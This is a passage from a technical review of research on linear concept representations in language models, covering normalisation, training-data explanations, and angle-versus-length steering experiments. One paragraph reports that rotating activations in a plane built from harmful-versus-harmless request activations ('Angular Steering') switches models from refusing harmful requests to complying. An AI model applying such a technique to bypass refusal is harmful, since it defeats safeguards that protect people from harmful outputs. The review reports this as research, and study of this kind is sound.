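| Mild | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Very cold | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A linear probe can tell hot from cold before normalisation but not after, because normalisation makes the two identical. However, a threshold on the first coordinate can then separate extreme temperatures from mild ones, which no threshold on that coordinate could do before. The post compares this folding to taking an absolute value.

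If we multiply the first coordinate by 5 instead of adding 2, the points (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) have first coordinates of about 0.97 and −0.97 after normalisation, so moderately warm and moderately cold become almost as distinct as the two extremes.

*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, by Ni, Guo and colleagues, proves that a network built only from linear maps and LayerNorm, with three neurons per layer, can correctly classify any m samples with any labels if it has enough layers. The number of layers needed grows in proportion to m. Such a network could learn the quadrant concept, for instance. Normalisation can therefore create or destroy a linear representation, depending on the weights the model learns around it.

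### Four tests

An argument has to do four things to explain linear representations:

- derive linearity from premises that do not already assume it;
- imply that linearity would weaken or disappear if someone removed the proposed cause;
- indicate which concepts will be linear, since some are and others are not;
- predict something that we did not already know.

The arguments for normalisation do unequally well.

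| Argument | Derives linearity? | Would removing normalisation matter? | Which concepts? | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components ignore length | No, it only excludes bounded regions | Yes | Does not say | Models without normalisation should have fewer concept directions |
| Clusters on a sphere fit inside caps | Yes, but it assumes the clusters | Perhaps little in high dimensions | Those with one compact cluster | Some probes should work better after normalisation |
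| Attention can select any key | Only for individual tokens | Yes, in very small models | Does not say | Some keys are impossible to select without scaling |
| Normalisation turns length into direction | Yes, for truth in a small model | Yes, in that model | Those that affect the activation's length | Truth is readable only after the normalisation step |
| Hidden variables lie on a sphere | Yes, under strong assumptions | No, similar proofs work in flat space | Variables that generate the data | A linear map recovers all of these variables |
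| Each coordinate has a share | No | No, any nonzero vector has shares | Does not say | None |

The scale argument has most difficulty explaining why some concepts are represented linearly and others are not. A normalisation layer treats every activation in the same way. Yet Lee and colleagues cite work in which the relation between countries and capitals was linear and the relation between companies and their chief executives was not, although the models had learned both well. Normalisation was present in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference. Lee and colleagues regard this as an open problem, and neither of the two candidate explanations they discuss involves normalisation.

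One reply is that normalisation is a background condition that makes concept directions possible or likely, while something else determines which concepts get them. Normalisation cannot be necessary for all linear readability, since averaged word vectors are linearly readable without it. It could still strengthen the tendency of transformers to represent concepts linearly. To find out, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar models with and without normalisation.

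Supporters can also say that the quadrant example sets too high a standard, because an explanation can identify a pressure without proving that the outcome is inevitable. Components begin by multiplying their normalised input by a matrix. They can read a concept direction in that one step, but need further non-linear steps to read the quadrant concept, so training might favour the direction. This is plausible, but the pressure comes from the matrix, and it would apply equally to a component that read the stream without normalisation.

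Only part of the scale argument survives these objections. Normalisation resolves the worry about polytopes. It gives a reason to ignore length when interpreting what a component reads, but this is much weaker than concluding that each concept has a fixed direction.

The argument from caps predicts that some probes work only after normalisation. *A Geometric Account* found that the two kinds of probe had similar accuracy, which gives no sign of such an advantage, but it may not have tested concepts for which the advantage would appear.

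The small truth model of Ravfogel and colleagues is the strongest counterexample to the objection that normalisation only restates the hypothesis. A linear direction appears in the model that was not there before, and it disappears without normalisation. The objection is therefore wrong about this case, although nobody has found the same mechanism in a large language model. But the result does not support the scale argument, which assumes that a vector's length carries no information that a component uses, because the truth model works only if the vectors for true and false statements differ in length.

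## Explanations from training data, the training objective and linear readouts

Several rival explanations do not involve normalisation and instead attribute concept directions to the training objective, the statistics of text, or the linear maps through which a transformer reads its activations. Much of the mathematics behind them concerns models with no normalisation layer. If the results carry over to transformers, transformers would probably have concept directions with or without normalisation.

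### From odds to parallel differences

In Park and colleagues' theory, a model's log odds for "king" against "queen" are h · (u_king − u_queen), the dot product of the final activation and the difference between two rows of the unembedding. They derive a probe from parallel differences between rows, but one can also derive the parallel differences from the probabilities.

Let a = u_king − u_queen and b = u_man − u_woman. Suppose that in every context the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman". Then h·a = h·b, so h·(a − b) = 0 for every activation h. If the activations span all d dimensions, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so a = b. If the log odds for the first pair are always twice those for the second, the same reasoning gives a = 2b, so the differences are still parallel.

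For example, let d = 2, and suppose that two contexts with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) give log odds of 2 and −1 for "king" over "queen". The difference between the two words' rows must then be (2, −1), and the same holds for any other pair with the same log odds in those contexts. The argument works for activations of any length.

Real text meets the condition only roughly. After "Black captured White's", "queen" is far more likely than "king", because nobody can capture a king in chess, but the same context doesn't make "woman" far more likely than "man". The derivation explains how regular odds lead to regular vectors, but not why the odds should be regular.

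### What gradient descent adds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) builds this argument into a simple model of next-token prediction, in which each token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royalty and gender. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

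Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave a given concept open. It assumes that the log odds between the concept's two values are the same in all of these contexts, whatever values the other concepts take. The differences for that concept are then parallel, ignoring any part of them outside the span of these contexts' activations. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent. It fails if, for example, a text collection mentions many more kings than queens but about as many women as men.

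Two limits weaken the theorem. For gender, it leaves out contexts that determine the gender, such as those containing "he" or "she". If a concept's two values are equally common, the log odds are zero, and the part of each difference that the theorem covers is also zero.

Jiang and colleagues also consider the assumption too strict for real language, and their main result does not depend on it. That result concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. In their model, "queen" has a probability of zero when the context establishes that the gender is male. A language model's probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the log odds and lengthening the differences between rows.

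The theorem isolates this part of training. Let w₁ be the activation for a context that settles only that some concept is present, and w₀ the activation for one that settles only that it is absent. For each pair of tokens that differ in this concept alone, gradient descent adjusts the difference Δ between their rows to reduce

exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀).

Each step adds a combination of w₁ and w₀ to Δ. The part of Δ outside their span stays the same, while Δ grows without limit. The differences for all pairs therefore converge to one direction, regardless of their initial values.

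Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (−1, 0), and the differences for two pairs start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. Training increases only the first coordinate of each. When it reaches 5, the differences are 23 degrees apart, and at 10 they are 11 degrees apart. But the gradient shrinks exponentially, so with very small steps, going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as going from 0 to 5. If training time is limited, the differences may end up only partly aligned.

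Another theorem covers the case where the activations are also trained. If all the vectors start orthogonal and equally long, w₁ − w₀ becomes parallel to the differences between rows, so one vector would work as both the probe and the steering vector. Jiang and colleagues found only partial agreement with this in Llama 2 7B. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence was more closely aligned with the French–Spanish difference in the unembedding than with other concepts, but the cosine similarities were much lower than in their simulations.

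Those simulations used three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies and probabilities. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. Training also had to include suitable contexts. In an example with three concepts, the direction of the second depended on the value of the first when every context revealed those two together. With a full range of contexts, each concept had one direction. This suggests a concept is more likely to get its own direction if text sometimes reveals it alone, although Jiang and colleagues found that a complete set of contexts was not always necessary.

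They conclude that linear structure is not specific to a model's architecture. Their theory treats the path from context to activation as a lookup table, with no layers or normalisation. But each logit is still a dot product, so the theory cannot show that concepts would be represented linearly without a linear readout.

### Analogies from word counts

Word embeddings are a good place to study the role of data, because they depend on little besides how often words occur near each other. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe choose the vectors so that, roughly,

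w_i · w_j ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur within a few words of each other. The right-hand side is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is zero when they occur together as often as they would by chance.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) showed that if the embeddings reproduce word co-occurrence statistics exactly, the squared distance between two words falls linearly as a related measure of their co-occurrence rises. If the offset from "king" to "queen" is the same as from "man" to "woman", the words in each pair are equally far apart, so both pairs must have the same value on this measure.

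In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, each of which multiplies the word's co-occurrence with other words by its own factor. Suppose "beard" occurs 1.5 times as often near masculine words as chance would predict and half as often near feminine ones, and royalty multiplies both figures by r. The PMI with "beard" is then log r + log 1.5 for "king" and log r + log 0.5 for "queen". The difference is log 3, the same as between "man" and "woman". Because the logarithm turns products into sums, changing a word's gender shifts its PMI with "beard" by the same amount whatever its other attributes are. The shift is likewise constant for any other word in place of "beard", so embeddings that reproduce the PMI satisfy the analogies exactly.

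The log-odds argument has the same structure, with contexts in place of neighbouring words. Both arguments derive parallel differences from constant ratios, but Korchinski and colleagues also give a reason for the ratios to be constant, which is that attributes affect a word's neighbours independently.

Korchinski and colleagues tested their predictions on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 19,544 analogy questions. As their model predicts, embeddings fitted to the logarithm of the ratio did better than those fitted to the raw ratio. They also deleted the co-occurrences of the word pairs that illustrate an analogy, so that "king", for instance, never occurred near "queen", and accuracy hardly fell. Their model explains this too, because nearly all the evidence about a word's gender comes from its co-occurrence with other words, such as "beard".

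Some older theories of word analogies assumed that each word has a hidden position in a space of meanings, and that these positions are spread evenly in every direction. Korchinski and colleagues object that this spherical assumption would make all the important eigenvalues of the table of PMI values equal, whereas in real text they vary widely. Analogies also follow without the assumption.

### Circles and hierarchies

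Word counts may also explain why some concepts are not single directions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. A twelve-by-twelve table of these frequencies therefore has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. If neighbouring months occur together most often, the main coordinates of month m, apart from a constant one, are proportional to cos(30m°) and sin(30m°), which trace a circle.

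Karkada and colleagues prove such results for word embeddings and report that the predictions match large language models. Historical years, for example, form a smooth curve. At moderate embedding dimensions, the geometry survives even if the training data contains no sentence that mentions two months. The same theory therefore covers both straight and curved representations of concepts.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the approach to hierarchies. They found that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, and that the measure of co-occurrence they used falls by about 70 per cent for each step between two words. From this pattern they proved that the embeddings' main axes separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. The unembedding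 of Gemma 2B showed the same order.

Park and colleagues had explained the geometry of hierarchies by the purpose of concept vectors, since changing "bird" to "fish" should not affect whether the model's output is about an animal. Nava and Wyart's result suggests that word counts alone could produce approximate orthogonality.

### How often a fact appears

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an effect of data in full-sized language models. They studied factual relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate one matrix W and one vector b such that

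(final activation for the object) ≈ W × (middle-layer activation for the subject) + b.

They then used this map to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as Miles Davis's instrument. They call the success rate of these edits "causality", and treat a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality exceeds 0.9.

Causality rose with the average number of times the subject and object appeared together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone. In OLMo 7B, relations consistently became linear once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. The point in training at which a relation reached the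 threshold did not seem to matter. In the OLMo models, relations that were frequent enough were already linear after 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the training data.

This may explain why the relation for capitals is linear and the one for chief executives is not. The relation between stars and constellations is an even clearer case. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but causality was only 44 per cent. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average. A model can therefore recall facts accurately without storing the relation in linear form.

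Linearity can also be used to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a rule for this using linearity measures from OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65 per cent of the objects, compared with 42 per cent for estimates based on the models' probabilities and accuracy.

The evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data. Frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having more regular answers. Representing each relation with its own matrix is a looser kind of linearity than representing a concept as a single direction. Unlike the scale argument for normalisation, however, the data account can predict which relations will be linear.

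### How alignment develops during training

Jiang and colleagues' theorems describe where training would end up if it continued forever. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) work out the whole course of training for a simplified network. Its inputs have two binary properties, which they call shape (circle or square) and colour (red or blue). They measure α, the cosine between the offset from circle to square among red objects and the same offset among blue objects. If α = 1, shape has the same direction for both colours.

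The measure has a simple formula. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose the average activation for each kind of object is sp + cq + scr, where the vectors p, q and r are orthogonal. The shape offset is then 2(p + r) for red objects and 2(p − r) for blue ones, so

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ||r||²/||p||².

The ratio ν compares the part of the activation that depends on the combination of shape and colour with the part that depends on shape alone.

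For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that α ends at

α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y the ratio for the targets that the network has to produce. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, α is 0.60 for the inputs, 0.92 for the targets and 0.82 for the trained network. It reaches exactly 1 only if the inputs or the targets already have a perfect shape direction. So in this network, linear structure comes from the data and the task, not from a layer that fixes the length of activations.

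Under fairly mild conditions, α rises above its final value and then falls back. With smaller initial weights, α gets closer to 1 and stays near it for longer. A network can therefore have nearly perfect concept directions for most of its training, even if it would eventually lose them.

This matters for language models because the long contexts they train on are nearly always unique, so each comes with just one correct next token. If every combination of shape and colour has its own unrelated label, the labels are equally far apart and ν_y = 1. With ν_x = 0.25 as before, the formula gives a final α of only 0.33. Yang and colleagues' version for deeper networks gives 0.10 in the last of six hidden layers.

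*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports a similar result in small transformers. One of its artificial languages has contexts such as "dark red, small circle", each with a single correct label such as "red circle". Nothing in the eight labels indicates that a red circle and a red square share a colour. Early in training, the activations nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. With further training, especially in larger models, they moved towards an arrangement in which all eight labels are equally far apart.

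In that final arrangement, a linear probe could still read the colour, because a linear classifier can split eight equidistant points in any way. But the offset from red to blue would no longer be constant, because the offset for circles would be orthogonal to the one for squares. Large language models may stop training well before this point, which would help explain why they have concept directions.

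Yang and colleagues also studied very wide networks with a non-linear step, and proved that two common kinds of non-linear function cannot increase a positive α and generally reduce it. They then tested 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Removing the non-linear function from the MLP just before the measurement increased α for all 18. As predicted, probes also tended to generalise better. They did as well or better for 17 of the concepts, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

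### Does a linear readout require linear concepts?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) attribute linear structure to the transformer architecture. A transformer uses linear maps to copy information between tokens and to turn the final activation into logits. They argue that any concept a model passes through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

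Saurez and colleagues' theorem applies to "communicable" concepts. For the unembedding, a concept is communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and some weighted sum of the logits gives its value in every context. The logits are W_U h, where W_U is the unembedding matrix and h is the activation, so a sum with weights φ equals w·h, where w = W_Uᵀφ. If the concept has the same value in two contexts, w·h is the same in both, so the difference between their activations is orthogonal to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that all the information about the concept lies in a subspace that does not depend on the context.

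The theorem assumes most of what it is supposed to explain, because the definition of a communicable concept already requires a vector w that works as a linear probe in every context. The theorem would also hold for an untrained network, since for any weights φ we could call the resulting value of w·h a concept, and that concept would have a fixed subspace. It also doesn't rule out concepts that a model uses only through non-linear steps.

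Saurez and colleagues make a more substantial argument from limited capacity. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so they argue that the best solution is for tokens to share directions according to meaning, with "cat" and "dog" having a common "mammal" component. But a shortage of dimensions only forces tokens to share directions. For those directions to match meaningful concepts, many tokens must also have semantic attributes in common, which Saurez and colleagues assume.

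In this theory, normalisation preserves linear structure but does not produce it. Saurez and colleagues prove that LayerNorm maps a fixed concept direction to another fixed direction, unless the original is parallel to the all-ones vector, and divides the concept's strength by the activation's standard deviation.

To test what happens without a linear readout, they also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the unembedding with an MLP. In one run, the MLP solved about 95 per cent of new problems, while a linear probe trained on the same activations solved only about 20 per cent. Guessing would give about 1 per cent, so some information about the answer was still linearly readable. In some runs with other random seeds, the embeddings of the numbers formed circles, and the linear probe succeeded.

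Without a linear readout, linear structure was no longer necessary. This supports the explanation, which predicts that removing the proposed cause will weaken the effect. But part of the result follows from the definitions. An ordinary unembedding is a linear probe for the next token, so if a model is 95 per cent accurate with one, its answers must be linearly readable 95 per cent of the time. A standard MLP also ends in a linear map, so with the new readout the answer must still be linearly readable one step later, inside the MLP.

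Saurez and colleagues present the experiment as an alternative to Jiang and colleagues' view that training dynamics produce linear structure regardless of architecture. The two accounts are closer than this suggests, because both include a linear readout. Neither shows that a transformer must represent a concept such as sentiment linearly several layers before the output.

Some of their other evidence does not depend on the theorem. They used the activation for a word such as "mammal" as a ready-made probe and tested it on descriptions that did not contain the word. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head sorted animals into six classes with 84 per cent accuracy and emotional sentences into six classes with 52 per cent. In GPT-2 Small, accuracy on animals was 25 per cent, not far above the 17 per cent expected by chance. Reporting only the best head inflates these numbers, but the larger model's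 results are still evidence that a word and descriptions of its meaning share a direction.

### The wrong layer

Most of this theory covers the last layer, but researchers usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a model. Lee and colleagues list several examples. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and become less effective towards the output. Probe accuracy for place and time levels off about halfway through. In a 28-layer model, linear methods for concepts such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Researchers found non-linear representations most often in the last layer, where the theory gives most reason to expect linear ones.

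Lee and colleagues consider this an open problem. The argument from the unembedding does not apply to the middle layers, because many non-linear steps separate them from the output. They suggest that networks may tend to retrieve information with little computation, which would favour representing concepts so that the next component can read them in one step. This explanation would apply to middle layers, but they call it largely speculative, and it does not obviously predict a decline towards the final layers.

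Yang and colleagues' theory does not produce a peak in the middle either. In their deep linear networks, α rises or falls steadily with depth, from its value for the inputs to its value in the last layer. They observed such a rise in DINOv3, a vision model, but language models do not usually show this pattern.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest a possible reason for the decline. In their small transformers, the arrangement that depends only on labels was generally strongest near the output, while groupings by shared meaning could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. The last layer has to separate possible next tokens, and may lose structure that the middle layers keep as a result. They leave a detailed study of this to future work. Their result would not explain why concepts such as truth first become more linearly readable between the input and the middle layers.

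## Whether concepts are stored in angle or in length

The scale argument for normalisation predicts that probes should find concepts in an activation's direction and not in its length, because concepts stored in length would be of little use if no component reads the length of the residual stream. Explanations based on training data or linear readouts make no particular prediction about length, so finding concepts there would count mainly against the scale argument.

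### Probes with and without length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva ran this test on seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw activations h, one on the normalised vectors h/||h||, and one on the norm ||h|| alone. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two of the models, with chance at about 50.

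| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: raw | Normalised | Length only | Gemma 2 9B: raw | Normalised | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6 | 81.1 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| CivilComments | 84.0 | 83.9 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 53.4 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 48.8 |
| IMDB | 88.5 | 88.4 | 47.9 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, normalisation changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy using length alone was between 45 and 58 per cent.

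A probe given only an activation's length is at a disadvantage because it has one number to work with, and most single coordinates would probably predict sentiment poorly too. Comparing probes on raw and normalised activations is more informative, because it measures how much a probe loses without length.

### How much lengths vary

That comparison means little if all activations have nearly the same length, because normalisation then divides them all by nearly the same number. Aparin and Gaintseva also measured the coefficient of variation of the lengths, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, it was typically about 10 to 15 per cent. Three-quarters of the way through each model, it depended heavily on the choice of tokens:

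| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The figures for all prompt tokens are so high largely because, in Llama and Qwen, the first token's activation can be far longer than the others. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's large variation at the last token to the extra normalisation layers after its components.

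In Llama and Qwen, the vectors for the last prompt tokens lie fairly close to a sphere, so it is unsurprising that normalising them made no difference to probes. Gemma is a stricter test because its vector lengths vary by more than half their mean, yet normalisation still reduced probe accuracy by less than one point.

Similar lengths need not result from normalisation. Guda (2026) points out in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that high-dimensional vectors vary little in length if their coordinates are roughly independent and normally distributed. For 4,096 such coordinates, the coefficient of variation would be only about 1.1 per cent. Real activations vary more in length than this, so their coordinates must depart from these conditions.

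### Steering by rotation

If a concept depends on angle, it seems natural to steer by changing only the angle. Adding a vector usually changes the length as well. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, instead rotate the activation towards a concept direction. Let u be the concept direction, with length 1, and let θ be the angle between u and the activation h. The steered activation is

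h′ = ||h|| × [ (sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ) × h/||h|| + (sin(tθ)/sin θ) × u ].

The number t is the fraction of the angle between the activation and u that the rotation covers. At t = 0 the activation stays where it is, and at t = 1 it points along u. Its length is the same for every t.

In the earlier steering example, h = (1, 3, 1) has length 3.32 and is 72 degrees from v = (2, 1, −2). Adding v gives (3, 4, −1), which is 38 degrees from v but has length 5.10. Rotating h halfway towards v gives about (1.99, 2.55, −0.75), which is 36 degrees from v and still has length 3.32.

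On TruthfulQA, rotation raised the average multiple-choice score of Llama 3.1 8B from 38.2 to 53.2 per cent, compared with 42.0 for the additive method of Li and colleagues. Rotation also raised the combined score for truthful and informative written answers from 48.2 to 54.6 per cent, while the additive method lowered it to 40.3. But You and colleagues chose t separately for each token and left activations alone if they already pointed far enough towards truthfulness. The additive method had no such step, so some of rotation's advantage may come from steering selectively.

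Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane. If b₁ and b₂ are orthogonal vectors of length 1 that span the plane, and p is the projection of h onto it, then

h′ = h − p + ||p|| (cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂),

where θ is the angle at which the projection should end up. For example, let h = (3, 4, 12) and let the plane consist of the first two coordinates. The projection has length 5, so setting θ to 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12). Both vectors have length 13.

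Vu and Nguyen argue from RMSNorm that direction, not length, is the basic unit of representation. They rotated the normalised copies that components read, rather than the residual stream itself. Two directions defined the plane of rotation, one taken from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the other from how that difference changes across layers. As the rotation went full circle, models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

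Two models with 3 billion parameters often wrote incoherent text under this method. Rotating only the activations with a positive component along b₁ largely solved the problem. Vu and Nguyen's method was also much less effective in a test reported in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026). It raised honesty by only 2.2 percentage points on average across nine pairs of model and dataset, and the effect did not increase steadily with the angle.

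Normalisation does not settle whether one should add or rotate. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) derives both methods from one rule, which is to move in the direction in which log(p₊/p₋) grows fastest. Here p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of desired and undesired activations. Suppose each group forms a bell-shaped cloud in flat space, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and a variance of 1 in every direction. At any activation x, the direction of fastest growth is then

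−(x − μ₊) + (x − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋.

This vector is the same everywhere, so following the rule means adding it to the activations. If the desired activations instead cluster around one point on a sphere and the undesired ones are spread evenly over it, following the rule means rotating activations towards that point. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how a trained model arranges its activations.

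### The same angle at different lengths

Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with a version of addition that reaches exactly the same angle. They set a target γ for the cosine between the steered activation and the concept direction, and chose how much to add at each token to reach it. Both methods then give the next component the same normalised input and differ only in the length of the steered activation.

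Addition leaves the part of h orthogonal to the concept unchanged, so changing the cosine from c to γ multiplies the length of h by √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). For an activation that starts orthogonal to the concept, this factor is 1.05 at γ = 0.3, 1.15 at γ = 0.5 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7.

At high γ, rotation led to much higher perplexity than the matched addition and reduced MMLU accuracy more. To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva then multiplied the rotated activation by a factor β. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average percentage-point improvement on the concept tasks, for β = 1.

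| Target γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20 per cent longer cut perplexity by almost half and was the best setting in all 70 runs. Changing β altered the task results by at most 2.5 points. Keeping the original length is therefore not the best choice under strong steering. Even longer activations might do better, since 1.2 was the largest factor tested.

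In practice this matters less than it seems. A model whose perplexity is 83 times the normal value is still useless, and steering at γ = 0.7 improved task performance less than steering at γ = 0.3, where length made almost no difference. Restoring the original length after adding the same vector to every token also had little effect. But the experiment shows that length can affect a model's output even when the angle is fixed, which needs an explanation if components ignore length.

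### How length affects later layers

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length acts as a token's capacity. They think strong rotation at a fixed length leaves too little room for the activation's other content, and that extra length compensates. But the next component receives the same normalised input for every β, so it cannot extract more from a longer activation. The effect of length must arise later, when components add their outputs to the unnormalised stream.

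The same update turns a longer stream less. Adding (0, 1) turns (5, 0) by 11.3 degrees but (10, 0) by only 5.7. In general, an update of length a at right angles to a stream of length r turns it by an angle whose tangent is a/r. This suggests another explanation for the effect of β. A strongly steered activation is unlike those the later components received in training, so their outputs may do harm, and a longer stream limits the harm because those outputs turn it less. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this explanation.

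The same effect limits the influence of later layers in an ordinary model. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers a simplified stream to which each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. After L layers, the stream's length is about √L. The next update turns the stream by about 27 degrees after 4 layers, 14 degrees after 16 and 7 degrees after 64. To overwrite what is already there, a layer has to add a vector about as long as the stream.

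*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that a model can compensate for the stream's growth by learning larger weights in later layers. But this compensation seems to be incomplete. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* measured the total angle through which token activations turned across a model's layers. In ordinary pre-norm models, this total grew more slowly than the number of layers. In models designed to limit the stream's growth, one of which had a stream about 120 times shorter, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth.

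Some apparent uses of length are really uses of direction. Entropy neurons, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) also examines, lower a model's confidence by lengthening the final activation along directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. This works only because of the directions involved, since multiplying the whole activation by any positive number has no effect on the output. The activation's length alone therefore cannot store the model's confidence.

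For example, suppose the unembedding ignores the third coordinate of (3, 4, 0). Doubling the whole vector and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same result as without doubling. Adding 12 to the third coordinate instead, then rescaling, gives (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The two coordinates that the unembedding uses shrink by the same factor, and so do all the logits. The size of the logits therefore depends on the angle between the activation and the ignored direction.

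### Equal displacements

Another way to compare angle and length is to disturb each and see which does more damage. The comparison has to control for the size of the disturbance. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Mangadoddi Srikar Vardhan and Lekkala Sai Teja moved each activation by the same distance δ in two ways. They changed its length by multiplying it by 1 + δ/||h|| or 1 − δ/||h||, chosen at random. They changed its direction by rotating it towards a random orthogonal vector, through the angle

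θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2||h||²)).

For an activation of length 20, δ = 1 means either a 5 per cent change in length or a rotation of 2.9 degrees. They applied the changes to every token at each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model that uses LayerNorm. They measured how much the model's loss on Wikipedia text rose from its baseline of 4.1. They also measured its accuracy on subject–verb agreement, where it had to give a higher probability to sentences like "The dogs run" than to "The dogs runs". Without the changes, the model was right 89.5 per cent of the time.

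| Displacement δ | Loss increase: length | Loss increase: direction | Drop in agreement: length | Drop in agreement: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

At the smallest displacement, changing direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing length. The ratio fell to 5.4 at δ = 5 and to 1.4 at δ = 20. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, the ratio was 56.8 at δ = 2, compared with 23.2 in the smaller model.

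The rotated and rescaled activations were displaced equally only at the first layer of the intervention. The experimenters disturbed the activations again at each layer, and later components responded to the earlier disturbances, so the displacements diverged. For δ = 5, the rotated activations were 35.9 from their original positions by layer 15, and the rescaled ones were 12.7 away. Part of the gap in loss therefore reflects how disturbances grow across layers. This growth is still informative, because a rotation affects components at once, while a change of length affects them only after further additions to the residual stream.

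At the largest displacements, the test also no longer separates the effect of direction from that of length. Typical activations had lengths of 15 to 25, so subtracting 20 from a length of 15 reverses the vector's direction.

At δ = 5, rotation multiplied the model's perplexity by about 43 but hardly affected subject-verb agreement, the choice between "run" and "runs". Changing length only doubled perplexity but lowered agreement accuracy by 20 points. Rotation may have done little harm to agreement because the two sentences in a pair are almost identical, and damage that lowers both probabilities equally doesn't change which is higher. This doesn't explain why changing length did so much harm.

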